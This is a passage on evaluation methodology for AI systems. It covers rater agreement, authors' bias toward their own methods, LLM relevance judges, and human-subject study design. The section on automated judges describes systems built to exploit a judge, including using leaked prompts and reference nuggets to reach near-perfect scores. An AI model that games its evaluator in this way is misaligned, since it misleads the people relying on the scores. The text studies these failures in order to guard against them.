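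Suppose two raters each pass 95 of 100 transcripts but fail a different five. They agree on 90 percent of the transcripts, but on none of the ones that either rater failed. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Okumura's study had the same percentage agreement and a much higher kappa. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored all 480 replies from 0 to 3 for causal caution, and Okumura checked it by scoring 50 of them without seeing the model's scores. The two agreed on 45 of the 50 (90 percent), never differed by more than one point, and had a kappa of 0.786. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.53, or about 27 matches in 50.

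This is good evidence that Okumura and the model applied the rubric similarly to those 50 replies. But all 50 answered requests for practical advice, and all came from Claude Opus 4.7, which also did the automated scoring. The check included no academic replies and none from the other three models, even though the study's main finding was that models are much less cautious in practical settings than in academic ones. Okumura also wrote the rubric, so the agreement cannot show whether it defines caution correctly. He lists these limits in the paper and treats the kappa as one line of supporting evidence.

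Raters can agree perfectly on an item that isn't valid. Suppose the patient-advice rubric has an item called "gives thorough advice", and its anchor for full marks is a reply of at least 300 words. Two raters who counted the words correctly would get a kappa of 1, but the item would still reward padding. Low agreement is more informative, because if two careful raters can't apply an item consistently, at least one of them is not measuring the construct well with it.

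Researchers nonetheless rely heavily on agreement. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, reviewed 39 papers that introduced systems for people to use with language models. The papers that checked reliability almost always measured agreement between raters. Only one tested whether questions meant to measure the same thing received consistent answers.

Agreement figures can depend on who collects them. FOTRES is a tool for assessing the risk an offender poses. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a pilot study that was not independent found "excellent" agreement between raters, while the only independent study, which was small, found low or medium agreement.

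A rubric can also leave out something important, and adding more raters who apply the same rubric won't reveal the omission. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow in which an AI agent drafts software design documents. On the team's rubric, older documents written by people averaged 58 percent and the agent's drafts 89 percent. The team also had 13 practitioners generate drafts and then interviewed them. Nine had found or suspected at least one concrete error, and one draft described the wrong component.

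The practitioners' drafts were not the ones scored with the rubric, so the interviews do not directly contradict the 89 percent. But the practitioners wanted to know whether the recorded design was right, and the rubric had no item for that. Klatt and colleagues conclude that high scores for structure do not by themselves show that people can trust a document. They learned this by asking people an open question, and a second rubric score for each document would not have revealed it.

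### How people rate their own methods

Scientists who develop methods for analysing data have the same conflict of interest as a team that rates its own chatbot. *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had compared their own methods with others. None reported a method that was good but not the best. Most of those claiming the best performance used only one or two measures. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on every one.

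The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) shows how to extract some information from such comparisons. In it, a statistician recalls a conference session on software for aligning short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was the best. Although each speaker had a reason to favour their own method, none had a reason to favour Bowtie over the other competitors.

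Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, turned this idea into a measurement. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. Suppose one paper introduces method B and reports that it beats the older method A. A later paper introduces C and compares it with both. The later authors want C to win but have no obvious stake in whether B beats A. Buchka and colleagues collected pairs of methods that had been compared both in a paper introducing one of the pair and in a later paper introducing a third method.

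| How they counted | Newer method won in the paper introducing it | Newer method won in later, neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate tests within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

The halves come from ties. If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half the time, so the neutral results suggest some real progress. By either count, only about a third of the newer methods' lead over an even split remained when their own authors were not the judges. This estimate is rough because Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, recorded only wins and losses, and could not calculate margins of error. The person extracting the results also knew which papers were neutral.

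Researchers can favor their own method without being dishonest. Buchka and colleagues point out that a team will probably look for a bug if its own method does badly, but is likely to accept the result if a competitor's does. Raters can do the same by rereading a transcript when their own system gets a surprisingly low score.

The bias can arise even without subjective ratings, as it has in machine learning. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for the largest models they tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was only about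 1.1 times. Many earlier papers had compared their optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW, and adjusting one setting in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast. A computer calculated all the scores, so blinding the raters would not have helped.

Unequal effort can produce a false winner even when both sides take the same test. In simulations, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two systems of identical true quality whose makers had tried different numbers of variants and reported the best. The system with more variants won 71 to 88 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected from a fair comparison. The best score among many variants is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new test items. Scoring the chosen variant on items not used to choose it kept the distortion below half a percentage point.

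Negative results may also go unpublished. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the differential equations of fluid flow, and found signs that many negative results were either not published or reported as positive.

### When the designers of a measure validate it

The closest evidence on teams that validate their own rubrics comes from studies of tools that predict whether someone will commit a violent or other criminal offence. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, gathered studies of nine such tools. They compared accuracy using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in studies that a tool's designers had co-written and 3.08 in independent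 studies. None of the 25 studies co-written by a tool's designers or translators disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

Part of the gap may have innocent explanations. Designers probably know best how to use their own tools, and the two groups of studies covered different sets of tools. About a third of the independent samples involved two tools that appeared in none of the designers' samples, and one of them was originally a measure of personality, not risk.

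Of three earlier reviews, one found the effect and two did not. But researchers who had co-authored two of the tools wrote one of those two, and designers of similar tools had supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues also note that neither formally tested whether the difference was significant.

Some reviewers now treat validation studies by a tool's developers separately. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* left such studies out of its main analysis, reducing the evidence from 36 studies to 27. Two tools had been validated only by their developers, so the main analysis could not assess those tools.

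### Safeguards for raters

The table lists five safeguards from weakest to strongest. They work best in combination, since an outside rater without clear anchors may simply guess.

| Safeguard | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors fixed in advance | The rater changed the standard after seeing the system's results | The rater may read borderline evidence generously |
| Blinding | The rater knowingly favoured one system | The rater may recognise a system by its style |
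| A second rater | The scores depend on one person's reading | Both raters may have the same interest |
| Outside raters | The raters gain from a high score | They may accept the team's choice of evidence without question |
| Adversarial re-scoring | Nobody has tried to argue for a lower score | The items may still be the wrong ones |

A team can show that it fixed its anchors in advance by publishing a dated copy before scoring anything. It then has to keep items even if they lower its system's score. Klatt and colleagues kept an item that gave credit for a document's revision history, although their agent's first drafts could not have one. Dropping it would have raised the agent's score for traceability from 79 to about 85 percent.

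Okumura was blind to the automated scores, so he could not copy them, but he knew what kind of reply he was rating. To prevent favouritism, raters must also not know which system produced each transcript, which is difficult when a rater built one of the systems. Presgraves would surely recognise Airi after eleven months, even with its name removed. The automated rater in Klatt and colleagues' study was not blind to the source either, because a label identified the agent's drafts as AI-generated.

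A second rater from the same team can reveal ambiguous items but has much the same reasons to want a high score. Outside raters should have had no part in the design and no stake in the result. For their interviews, Klatt and colleagues excluded the researcher who had built the workflow, a supervisor closely involved in designing it, and the person who wrote the document that participants had to recreate. Outside raters who use the builders' rubric are still limited to its items, as the blinded raters in the audiologist study were.

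In adversarial re-scoring, the team gives its evidence to someone who wants a lower score, such as the maker of a rival system. That person argues for the lowest score the rubric allows on each item, and a third party settles the disagreements. The scores that survive are more credible because someone competent has tried to lower them. Presgraves has published his rubric and assessments and invited others to do this, and a critic could begin with Airi's timer.

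None of the five safeguards corrects for unequal evidence unless the organisers also give raters the same kind and amount of material on every system. Raters would then have to either rate Airi from documents or spend eleven months with the other five systems.

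## Scoring by an automated judge that systems also use

An automated judge can score every system on the same material and is cheap enough to grade thousands of replies a day. But developers can also run the judge inside their own systems, which they can't do with a human rater. The patient-advice chatbot, for example, could draft five replies to each message, score them with the judge, and send the highest-scoring one. Search researchers have been able to measure how this affects an evaluation because human assessors have labelled many of the same results.

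### Comparing two leaderboards

A search system takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages. An assessor gives each passage a relevance label, for instance from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a full answer. Researchers often turn these labels into a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). They divide the label in position i by log₂(i + 1), so that passages lower down count for less, and add up the results. They then divide this total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. If only one passage is relevant and the system puts it second, the score is 1 / log₂ 3, or 0.63.

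To check whether an automated judge can replace people, researchers calculate every system's NDCG twice, once from human labels and once from the judge's, and compare the two leaderboards. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

τ = (S − R) / (S + R)

S is the number of pairs of systems in the same order on both leaderboards, and R is the number in reversed order. Suppose human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D, and the judge's labels rank them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, only A and B are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical leaderboards give a tau of 1, opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

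Tau depends heavily on which systems researchers include. Suppose two very poor systems are added to the example, and both leaderboards put them last in the same order. There are now 15 pairs and still only one reversal, so tau rises to 0.87, even though the judge is no better at comparing A with B, which may be the only comparison anyone cares about.

### Re-ranking every system with the judge's labels

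In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur (2024) released an open-source reproduction of Microsoft Bing's method for labeling relevance with a language model. That year, a TREC track scored search systems with both UMBRELA and human assessors. Upadhyay (2024) reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that the two leaderboards agreed closely across 77 entries from 19 teams, and suggested that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones.

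Clarke and Dietz wrote *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* in reply. They analysed 75 of the systems and confirmed the high overall agreement, with a tau of 0.89. Tau was 0.84 among the top 60 systems by human labels but only 0.51 among the top 20, so the leaderboards ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs in that group differently. Claims that a new method beats the best existing ones are comparisons within that top group.

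Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit the judge. It pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked them by the results. This system came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. For another entry, the team re-ranked the organisers' baseline results using a language model's relevance grades, which lifted the baseline from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th by human labels. Imitating the judge can therefore also improve a system.

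Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA as a component. They sorted each system's passages by the labels UMBRELA had already given them, keeping the original order for ties, and scored the new lists with both sets of labels.

| Systems compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
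| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which is close to perfect. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

Yet re-ranking also consistently improved the systems according to human labels, so developers would have had good reason to adopt UMBRELA, even though doing so made its scores a worse guide to which system was better.

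The measurement fails because the systems now share the judge's errors. When UMBRELA overrates a passage, every re-ranked system that retrieved it ranks it too high and gets credit for doing so under UMBRELA's labels. By those labels, no passage is out of order, and a system can lose points only for good passages it never retrieved.

Re-ranking by UMBRELA's labels would have raised the systems' scores on those labels even if the labels had been random numbers. The rise in the judge's scores is therefore no evidence that the systems improved. The evidence comes from the human labels, which the re-ranking did not use.

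The tau of −0.40 makes the collapse in agreement look more certain than it is. Five systems form only ten pairs, of which seven were reversed, and a random order would do at least that badly about 24 percent of the time. Clarke and Dietz also give no tau for the top five before re-ranking, and among the top 20 it fell by only 0.07. People had judged results for just 27 of the 301 queries, too few to separate similar systems reliably. Re-ranking with shared labels also makes systems more alike, so even a good judge would find them harder to rank. The most reliable comparison is among the top 60, where the share of reversed pairs rose from 8 to 18 percent.

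Some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 probably also existed before the re-ranking, because human assessors applied the relevance criteria more strictly than UMBRELA.

### Higher scores for related systems

A system can benefit from resembling the judge even if it doesn't contain the judge. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) re-ranked the same sets of 100 passages with several language models and with human labels. Sorting by the human labels gives the best possible order by human judgment. They also made damaged versions of this order, for instance by swapping the first and last passages. The table shows some of their results for 43 queries from 2019.

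| How the passages were ordered | NDCG by human labels | NDCG by Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Re-ranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorting by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Sorting by human labels, then swapping first and last | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The two rankings based on human labels beat the language model's ranking when scored with human labels, but lose to it when scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Scoring with Gemini's labels also puts the other six language-model rankings above a ranking based on human labels, even though those six came from models outside the Gemini family.

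Writing style does not seem to explain this. Balog and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite the documents in a sample of 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's relevance labels did not go up. More likely, language models make similar decisions about what counts as relevant, whoever wrote the text.

But the order based on human labels is circular too, because the same labels determined the order and scored it. Its score of 0.892 is therefore the highest possible with those passages. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini's labels have more in common with other models' rankings than with people's labels. It can't show that people are right, which Balog and colleagues assume by treating human assessments as the ground truth.

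*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse case by using eight existing ranking programs as judges. In roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons, these programs matched human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did. A developer may therefore be able to approximate an evaluation's judge with an ordinary ranking program, without knowing which judge it is.

Each program also tended to give its own rankings the highest scores, followed by those of programs from the same family. One family, RankLLaMA, has versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each version placed first when it was the judge, with the other second. At least one of these results must be wrong, and the conflict can be detected without human labels.

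### Secrets that systems can guess

One defence is to keep the judge's prompts and reference answers secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that secrecy fails. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and scored it on 19 report requests. For each request, human assessors had written 10 to 20 question-and-answer pairs, called nuggets, that a good report should cover. An automated judge counted how many nuggets each report covered and checked whether the report's citations supported its sentences.

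The researchers first let Crucible use the judge's own prompt to discard sentences with unsupported citations, which raised its citation score by 18 to 20 percent. With both the nuggets and the judge's prompts, it could reach 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers do not consider these scores a real achievement. When they read two reports on the same topic, one from the basic system and one written with the secret information, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. However, one researcher found the citations in the second report more trustworthy, so checking citations with the judge's prompt may be a useful feature as well as an exploit.

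A system can also guess nuggets that haven't leaked. For a report on lawsuits against Bayer, Crucible independently came up with one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered the company to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. Any competent writer on the subject might think of it. Guessing probably gets easier when organisers ask a language model to draft the nuggets and have people check them.

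Early results from TREC 2025 suggest the same. In one track, filtering citations with the judge's prompt raised the automated citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's variants scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks set different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an automated score near 0.98 for every variant could hide differences that matter to readers.

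*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a defence can work. Their software generates nuggets automatically from source documents. They attacked it with Crucible running on Llama, and found that basing the nuggets on documents and using Claude to write them protected the evaluation against circularity. The resulting leaderboard had a tau of 0.73 with one based on human-written nuggets, but only 0.51 with one scored entirely by hand. They did not test an attacker that used Claude and read the same documents.

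### Co-adaptation

Dietz, who worked on both Crucible and *DoGMaTiQ*, argues that adoption will gradually undermine automated judges even if nobody tries to cheat. The process, which Dietz calls a co-adaptation spiral, goes like this:

1. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about the systems available at the time.
2. Developers find that the judge also works well as a component, and many of them adopt it.
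3. The systems on the leaderboard increasingly share the judge's errors, so a high score reflects similarity to the judge as well as quality.
4. The leaderboard still looks healthy, and companies may deploy inferior systems that it ranks highly.

The agreement in the first step was measured on systems most of which did not contain the judge. Applying the result to systems that do contain it assumes that the agreement carries over, which the original study did not test.

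Dietz lists four conditions under which an automated judge produces reliable scores. The judge must be independent of the systems, answer narrow questions that people can inspect, rely on reference material that a language model cannot guess, and be checked repeatedly against human judgement. Evaluation organisers can design for the last three. Independence is harder to ensure because it depends on what other people build after the organisers have chosen their judge.

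The usual safeguards stop helping once developers copy them. If organisers average the scores of several judges, a developer can train a system against the same average. Varying the prompts does not change the signals that the underlying model responds to. If the labels are hidden, a good enough system may still predict them. Judges from different model families also share much of their training text, according to the University of New Hampshire's plain-language account of the argument.

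Dietz's argument shows that developers can build any safeguard they can run or predict into their systems, but not how quickly they will. An organiser who changes the judge every year and allows one submission per team might stay ahead of them for some time, for the same reason that new withheld test items work.

Dietz's remedy is to collect fresh human judgements on current systems in every cycle. Developers cannot build a human assessor into their systems, but they can train a model to imitate past assessors, and that model may learn the assessors' quirks along with their good judgement. Fresh judgements reduce this problem but do not remove it if the same people keep applying the same guidelines.

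A judge may also become less useful as systems improve, to the point where it stops being useful at all. It can distinguish between systems only on qualities that its underlying model recognises as relevant. Once the leading systems all have those qualities, their scores bunch together, even if an expert could still see large differences. Dietz expects this to happen even when a judge and a system have nothing in common, and suggests testing whether judges can still separate good systems from the best ones.

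### Whether human labels are the right standard

Clarke and Dietz treat human labels as the standard for measuring the judge. Thomas and colleagues object that disagreement between two evaluations does not alone show which one is wrong. Someone has to measure the validity of each, and human assessors make mistakes too.

They reserve the term "gold" for assessors who know the subject and needed the information themselves. Third parties never had that need and may not know the subject either. A language model is also a third party, so a fair comparison is with the people it would replace. In earlier work at Bing, a language model agreed with gold labels more often than third-party human judges did. According to Balog and colleagues, the Bing team had chosen the model's prompt for its agreement with feedback from real searchers. That would have given the model an advantage unless the team tested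 it on separate feedback.

Human labels can also depend on language models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that kept human assessors. An automated process combined groups of related queries into 105 longer requests, so probably nobody had ever needed exactly what a request asked for. GPT-4.1 then helped break each request into smaller topics, which people reviewed and edited where necessary. The assessors graded a passage largely by how many of these topics it covered. A dependence audit ought to record that a language model helped determine what the assessors looked for.

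Human labels are also incomplete. Assessors usually label only passages that earlier systems found, which puts an unusual new system at a disadvantage. In the 2021 data that Meng and colleagues used, people had labelled 97 percent of the top ten passages from the smaller RankLLaMA program, but only 76 percent for one version of Rank1, a newer program. Meng and colleagues think the missing labels probably made Rank1 look worse than it was.

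These points weaken any argument that relies on tau alone, because greater disagreement between a judge and human assessors after re-ranking does not necessarily mean the judge is wrong. But they do not make the scores above 0.95 credible, because sorting passages by any set of labels raises the score on those labels, whether or not the labels are correct.

Creating results of known quality is one way to find out which judge is wrong. Thomas and colleagues recommend damaging a good result in a controlled way, for instance by inserting off-topic documents or factual errors. A valid evaluation should give the damaged version a lower score. The patient-advice team could change a correct dose to a dangerous one in 50 replies, then see how often the automated judge and the human raters lower their scores. If the judge lowers its score for 45 of the replies and the raters lower theirs for 30, human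 ratings are the wrong standard for that item.

Thomas and colleagues also reject a ban on automated judges. It would be hard to draw the line, since a search service might employ a doctor to sort documents and an equally qualified doctor might grade the results. The evaluation instead needs to come closer to the real target than the system does. Evaluations have traditionally done this with more resources, such as days instead of a fraction of a second, a full description of the task, and human readers. When scores approach the maximum, Thomas and colleagues suggest making the evaluation more valid, which lowers scores again and gives developers something better to aim for.

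### Faults in questions and answer keys

Human standards can be faulty even when each question is meant to have a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems and tested AI agents on them. The team converted every answer to numbers instead of using a language model to compare formulas, because an automated judge would have been another source of error. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right.

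At this level of performance, even a few errors in the answer key would matter a great deal. With two wrong entries in a key of 50, a perfect solver would score 96 percent, less than the best agent scored. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and their key accepts the different choices the agents made. A key that accepted only one convention would have marked sound answers wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found through expert re-grading that some other physics evaluations were broken and that leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

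Adjusting an answer key after reading the systems' answers is one way the key can come to depend on those systems, and an audit looks for this. The adjustment is defensible here because a physicist can redo the calculation under each convention and check the answer without relying on the agent. No similar calculation can settle whether a reply to a worried patient was sympathetic enough.

Corrections to the answer key can still favour strong systems if researchers check the key only when such a system disagrees with it. Researchers will then miss wrong answers that match a wrong key. They can guard against this by also rechecking a random sample of the answers they marked as correct.

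### Checking a judge before relying on it

A team that wants to compare several patient-advice chatbots with an automated judge could proceed as follows:

1. Ask every maker whether the judge, or a similar model, selected replies, filtered training data or supplied training scores. Count missing answers as yes.
2. Have clinicians rate a sample of conversations from every chatbot. Compare their ranking with the judge's, and report the agreement among the leading chatbots separately.
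3. Simulate adoption. Generate five replies to each message from every chatbot, keep the one that the judge scores highest, and have clinicians rate the selected replies without seeing the judge's scores.
4. Compare the two rankings again. If they agree much less than before, the judge will become unreliable once makers start using it in this way.
5. Repeat the comparison with new conversations and new ratings whenever substantially different chatbots enter.

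The third step can also reveal a product improvement, as it did for the search systems. The makers could then keep the judge as a component while the team relies on clinicians to compare the chatbots.

Hiding the judge's scores from the clinicians is important. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn that people who see a machine's labels first may simply approve them. The clinicians' ratings would then agree with the judge's without providing an independent check.

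A team with little money may have to accept a weaker check. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that automated labels were too generous, but suggests that they may still provide a stable baseline when a team can afford only one human annotator. This held for NDCG and for a score based on how high the first relevant result appears. The labels were inadequate for comparing systems by the proportion of relevant documents in the top ten, so a team needs to validate its judge on the score it plans to report.

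## Running a human-subject study

Clinicians who score a chatbot's replies to check an automated judge are raters. They apply criteria to transcripts, as the blinded audiologists did in the study of the AI audiologist. Subjects use the system themselves, and researchers record what they do, understand or remember afterward.

A study in which raters apply the patient-advice rubric cannot establish whether its twelve items are the right ones, however many raters it uses. If people who consulted the chatbot get better at recognising when they need a doctor, that is evidence from outside the rubric, because the chatbot could have scored highly without any such improvement.

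Using a system doesn't necessarily make someone a subject in this sense. If 200 people talk to the chatbot and then answer the question "Did it ask which medicines you take?", they are only scoring a rubric item again. Experts can also be subjects, for example if doctors make diagnoses with a system's help and researchers check how many are right.

### Designing the comparison

The patient-advice team could test its rubric in six steps:

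1. State the effect that the framework predicts. If the rubric measures clinical skill, people who consult a higher-scoring chatbot should more often choose the right next step, such as waiting, booking an appointment or calling an ambulance. The team should also write down the smallest improvement that would matter to patients.
2. Build two versions that differ on the framework's items but are otherwise alike. Both use the same underlying model and the same interface. One gets rules derived from the rubric, and the other gets equally long rules about unrelated things, such as spelling and layout. Raters then score some transcripts to confirm that the two versions really do differ on the rubric.
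3. Assign people to versions at random, and compare the groups as assigned, including people who barely used the chatbot.
4. Measure performance, understanding or later behaviour as well as opinion.
5. Keep the framework's wording out of the questionnaire.
6. Register the analysis by publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan names the main outcome, the number of people, the rules for excluding anyone and the statistical test.

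The check on rubric scores in the second step matters most if the study finds no effect. Without it, that result could mean either that the rubric's items don't help patients or that the two chatbots behaved the same.

To keep the study safe, participants could play patients from written case descriptions, which would also give each case a correct answer. The table shows how the team might choose its measures.

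| Rubric item | Question that only repeats the item | Measure from outside the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor | Did the chatbot explain when to see a doctor? | Which of six new sets of symptoms does the person say need urgent care? |
| Asks which medicines the patient takes | Did the chatbot ask about your medicines? | Does the person avoid a painkiller that clashes with a medicine in the case description? |
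| Gives thorough advice | How thorough was the advice? | What does the person remember a week later? |

The questions in the middle column favour the chatbot that follows the rubric even if its advice is useless. Those in the right-hand column could favour either version.

The team must also decide whether each participant uses one version of the chatbot or both. Having everyone use both requires far fewer participants, because the team can compare each person's results across the two versions. But participants can then guess more easily what the study is about, and what they learn from one version may carry over to the other. In this design, half the participants should start with each version.

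### How many people to recruit

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance level, meaning that they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

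Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | About 26 |
| 0.5 | About 64 |
| 0.3 | About 175 |
| 0.2 | About 393 |

If 50 percent of people choose the right next step with the ordinary chatbot and 65 percent do with the rubric-based one, the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. Most developers would be very pleased with that improvement, but they would need about 350 people to detect it reliably.

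Ma and colleagues found only five studies with more than 30 participants among the 39 papers in the SPHERE review of systems that people use with language models. A study with two groups of 15 can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

A study needs fewer people when each person uses both versions. If the correlation between people's results on the two versions is 0.5, about 34 people in total are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Whether each person uses one version or both, conclusions about the rubric in general require several pairs of chatbots.

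### Testing the Evaluative AI framework

Evaluative AI is a framework that Tim Miller proposed in 2023 for designing systems that help people make decisions. It makes a prediction that a study of this kind can test, although it isn't a scoring rubric. Miller argued that when a system recommends an answer, people engage too little with the reasons for it. In his view, the system should instead present evidence for and against each plausible option and let people choose what to examine.

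Kornowicz (*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, 2024) built a system on this principle and tested it in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw descriptions of four individuals, with 20 characteristics such as age, part-time work and whether they had a university degree, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Participants received £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

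Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability that an individual earned more than the median, and o is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The statistical model that supplied the advice scored 0.178.

| Group | Help from the model | People | Average Brier score |
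|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Its estimated probability | 77 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 |
| Control | None | 62 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | Both | 81 | 0.201 |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 |

Kornowicz predicted that the Evaluative AI group would make the best decisions. Its decisions were the worst on average, although the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154 after correcting for multiple tests). The group also took about 10 seconds longer per decision than the control group.

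Too small a sample is not a good explanation for the null result. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, a rough 95 percent interval for the Evaluative AI group's accuracy runs from 0.01 better to 0.07 worse than the control group's. The data are therefore consistent with a substantial loss in accuracy, but with almost no gain.

Kornowicz randomly assigned people to groups, then excluded 21 who failed questions about the instructions. This is a weakness because the instructions differed between groups, so the people who remained may have differed too. Another 42 withdrew at various points. A team expecting similar losses would need to recruit about 75 people for every 64 it wanted to analyse.

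The experiment also gave the framework little chance to help. The control group's estimates were nearly as good as the model's, so even people who used the evidence perfectly might have gained little from it. Miller intended the framework for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, which usually call for expertise, but these participants were laypeople guessing strangers' incomes. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that Evaluative AI wouldn't help a doctor. But a reviewer with a checklist of the features Kornowicz was testing would have ticked every item, since the system made no recommendation, offered evidence on both sides and let users decide when to look at it.

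Kornowicz reports that another 2024 experiment, by Le and colleagues, had the opposite result. A similar system led to better decisions than one that made recommendations, and took no more time. Le's participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz's participants had to click a button to see evidence, and 34 of the 91 did not open all of it in every round. This may explain the different results, but the tasks, payments and presentation of the evidence also differed, so nobody can tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

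A later experiment compared similar kinds of help on a different task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether a theme was present in a text. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with a recommendation, with a recommendation plus one of two kinds of additional help, or with evidence and no recommendation. As the title indicates, similar performance can conceal a difference in bias. The main outcomes came from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes:

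- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of real themes that a person detects, F is the proportion of texts without the theme in which the person reports it anyway, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one person has an H of 84 percent and an F of 16 percent, and another has an H of 93 percent and an F of 31 percent. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but their criteria are about 0 and −0.5, so the second person reports themes much more readily.

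The patient-advice team should measure both missed emergencies and unnecessary ambulance calls. If a study counted only missed emergencies, a chatbot that frightened everyone into calling an ambulance would look excellent, even though it had not helped anyone tell an emergency from a minor complaint.

Other developers have built systems to fit the Evaluative AI framework before testing whether the systems help. In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer and leave a study with dermatologists for later. That study would come much closer to the setting Miller had in mind.

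### Opinion, proxy tasks and performance

Many researchers ask people what they think of a system because that is quicker than measuring how well people perform with it. In the SPHERE review, 25 papers reported quantitative results from people using a system on a task, and eight of those reported only ratings on scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Other researchers use a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one.

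Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both shortcuts. They showed people photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The simulated AI was wrong on 6 of 24 meals. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

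In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds of explanation, in random order.

| Outcome | Similar meals | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
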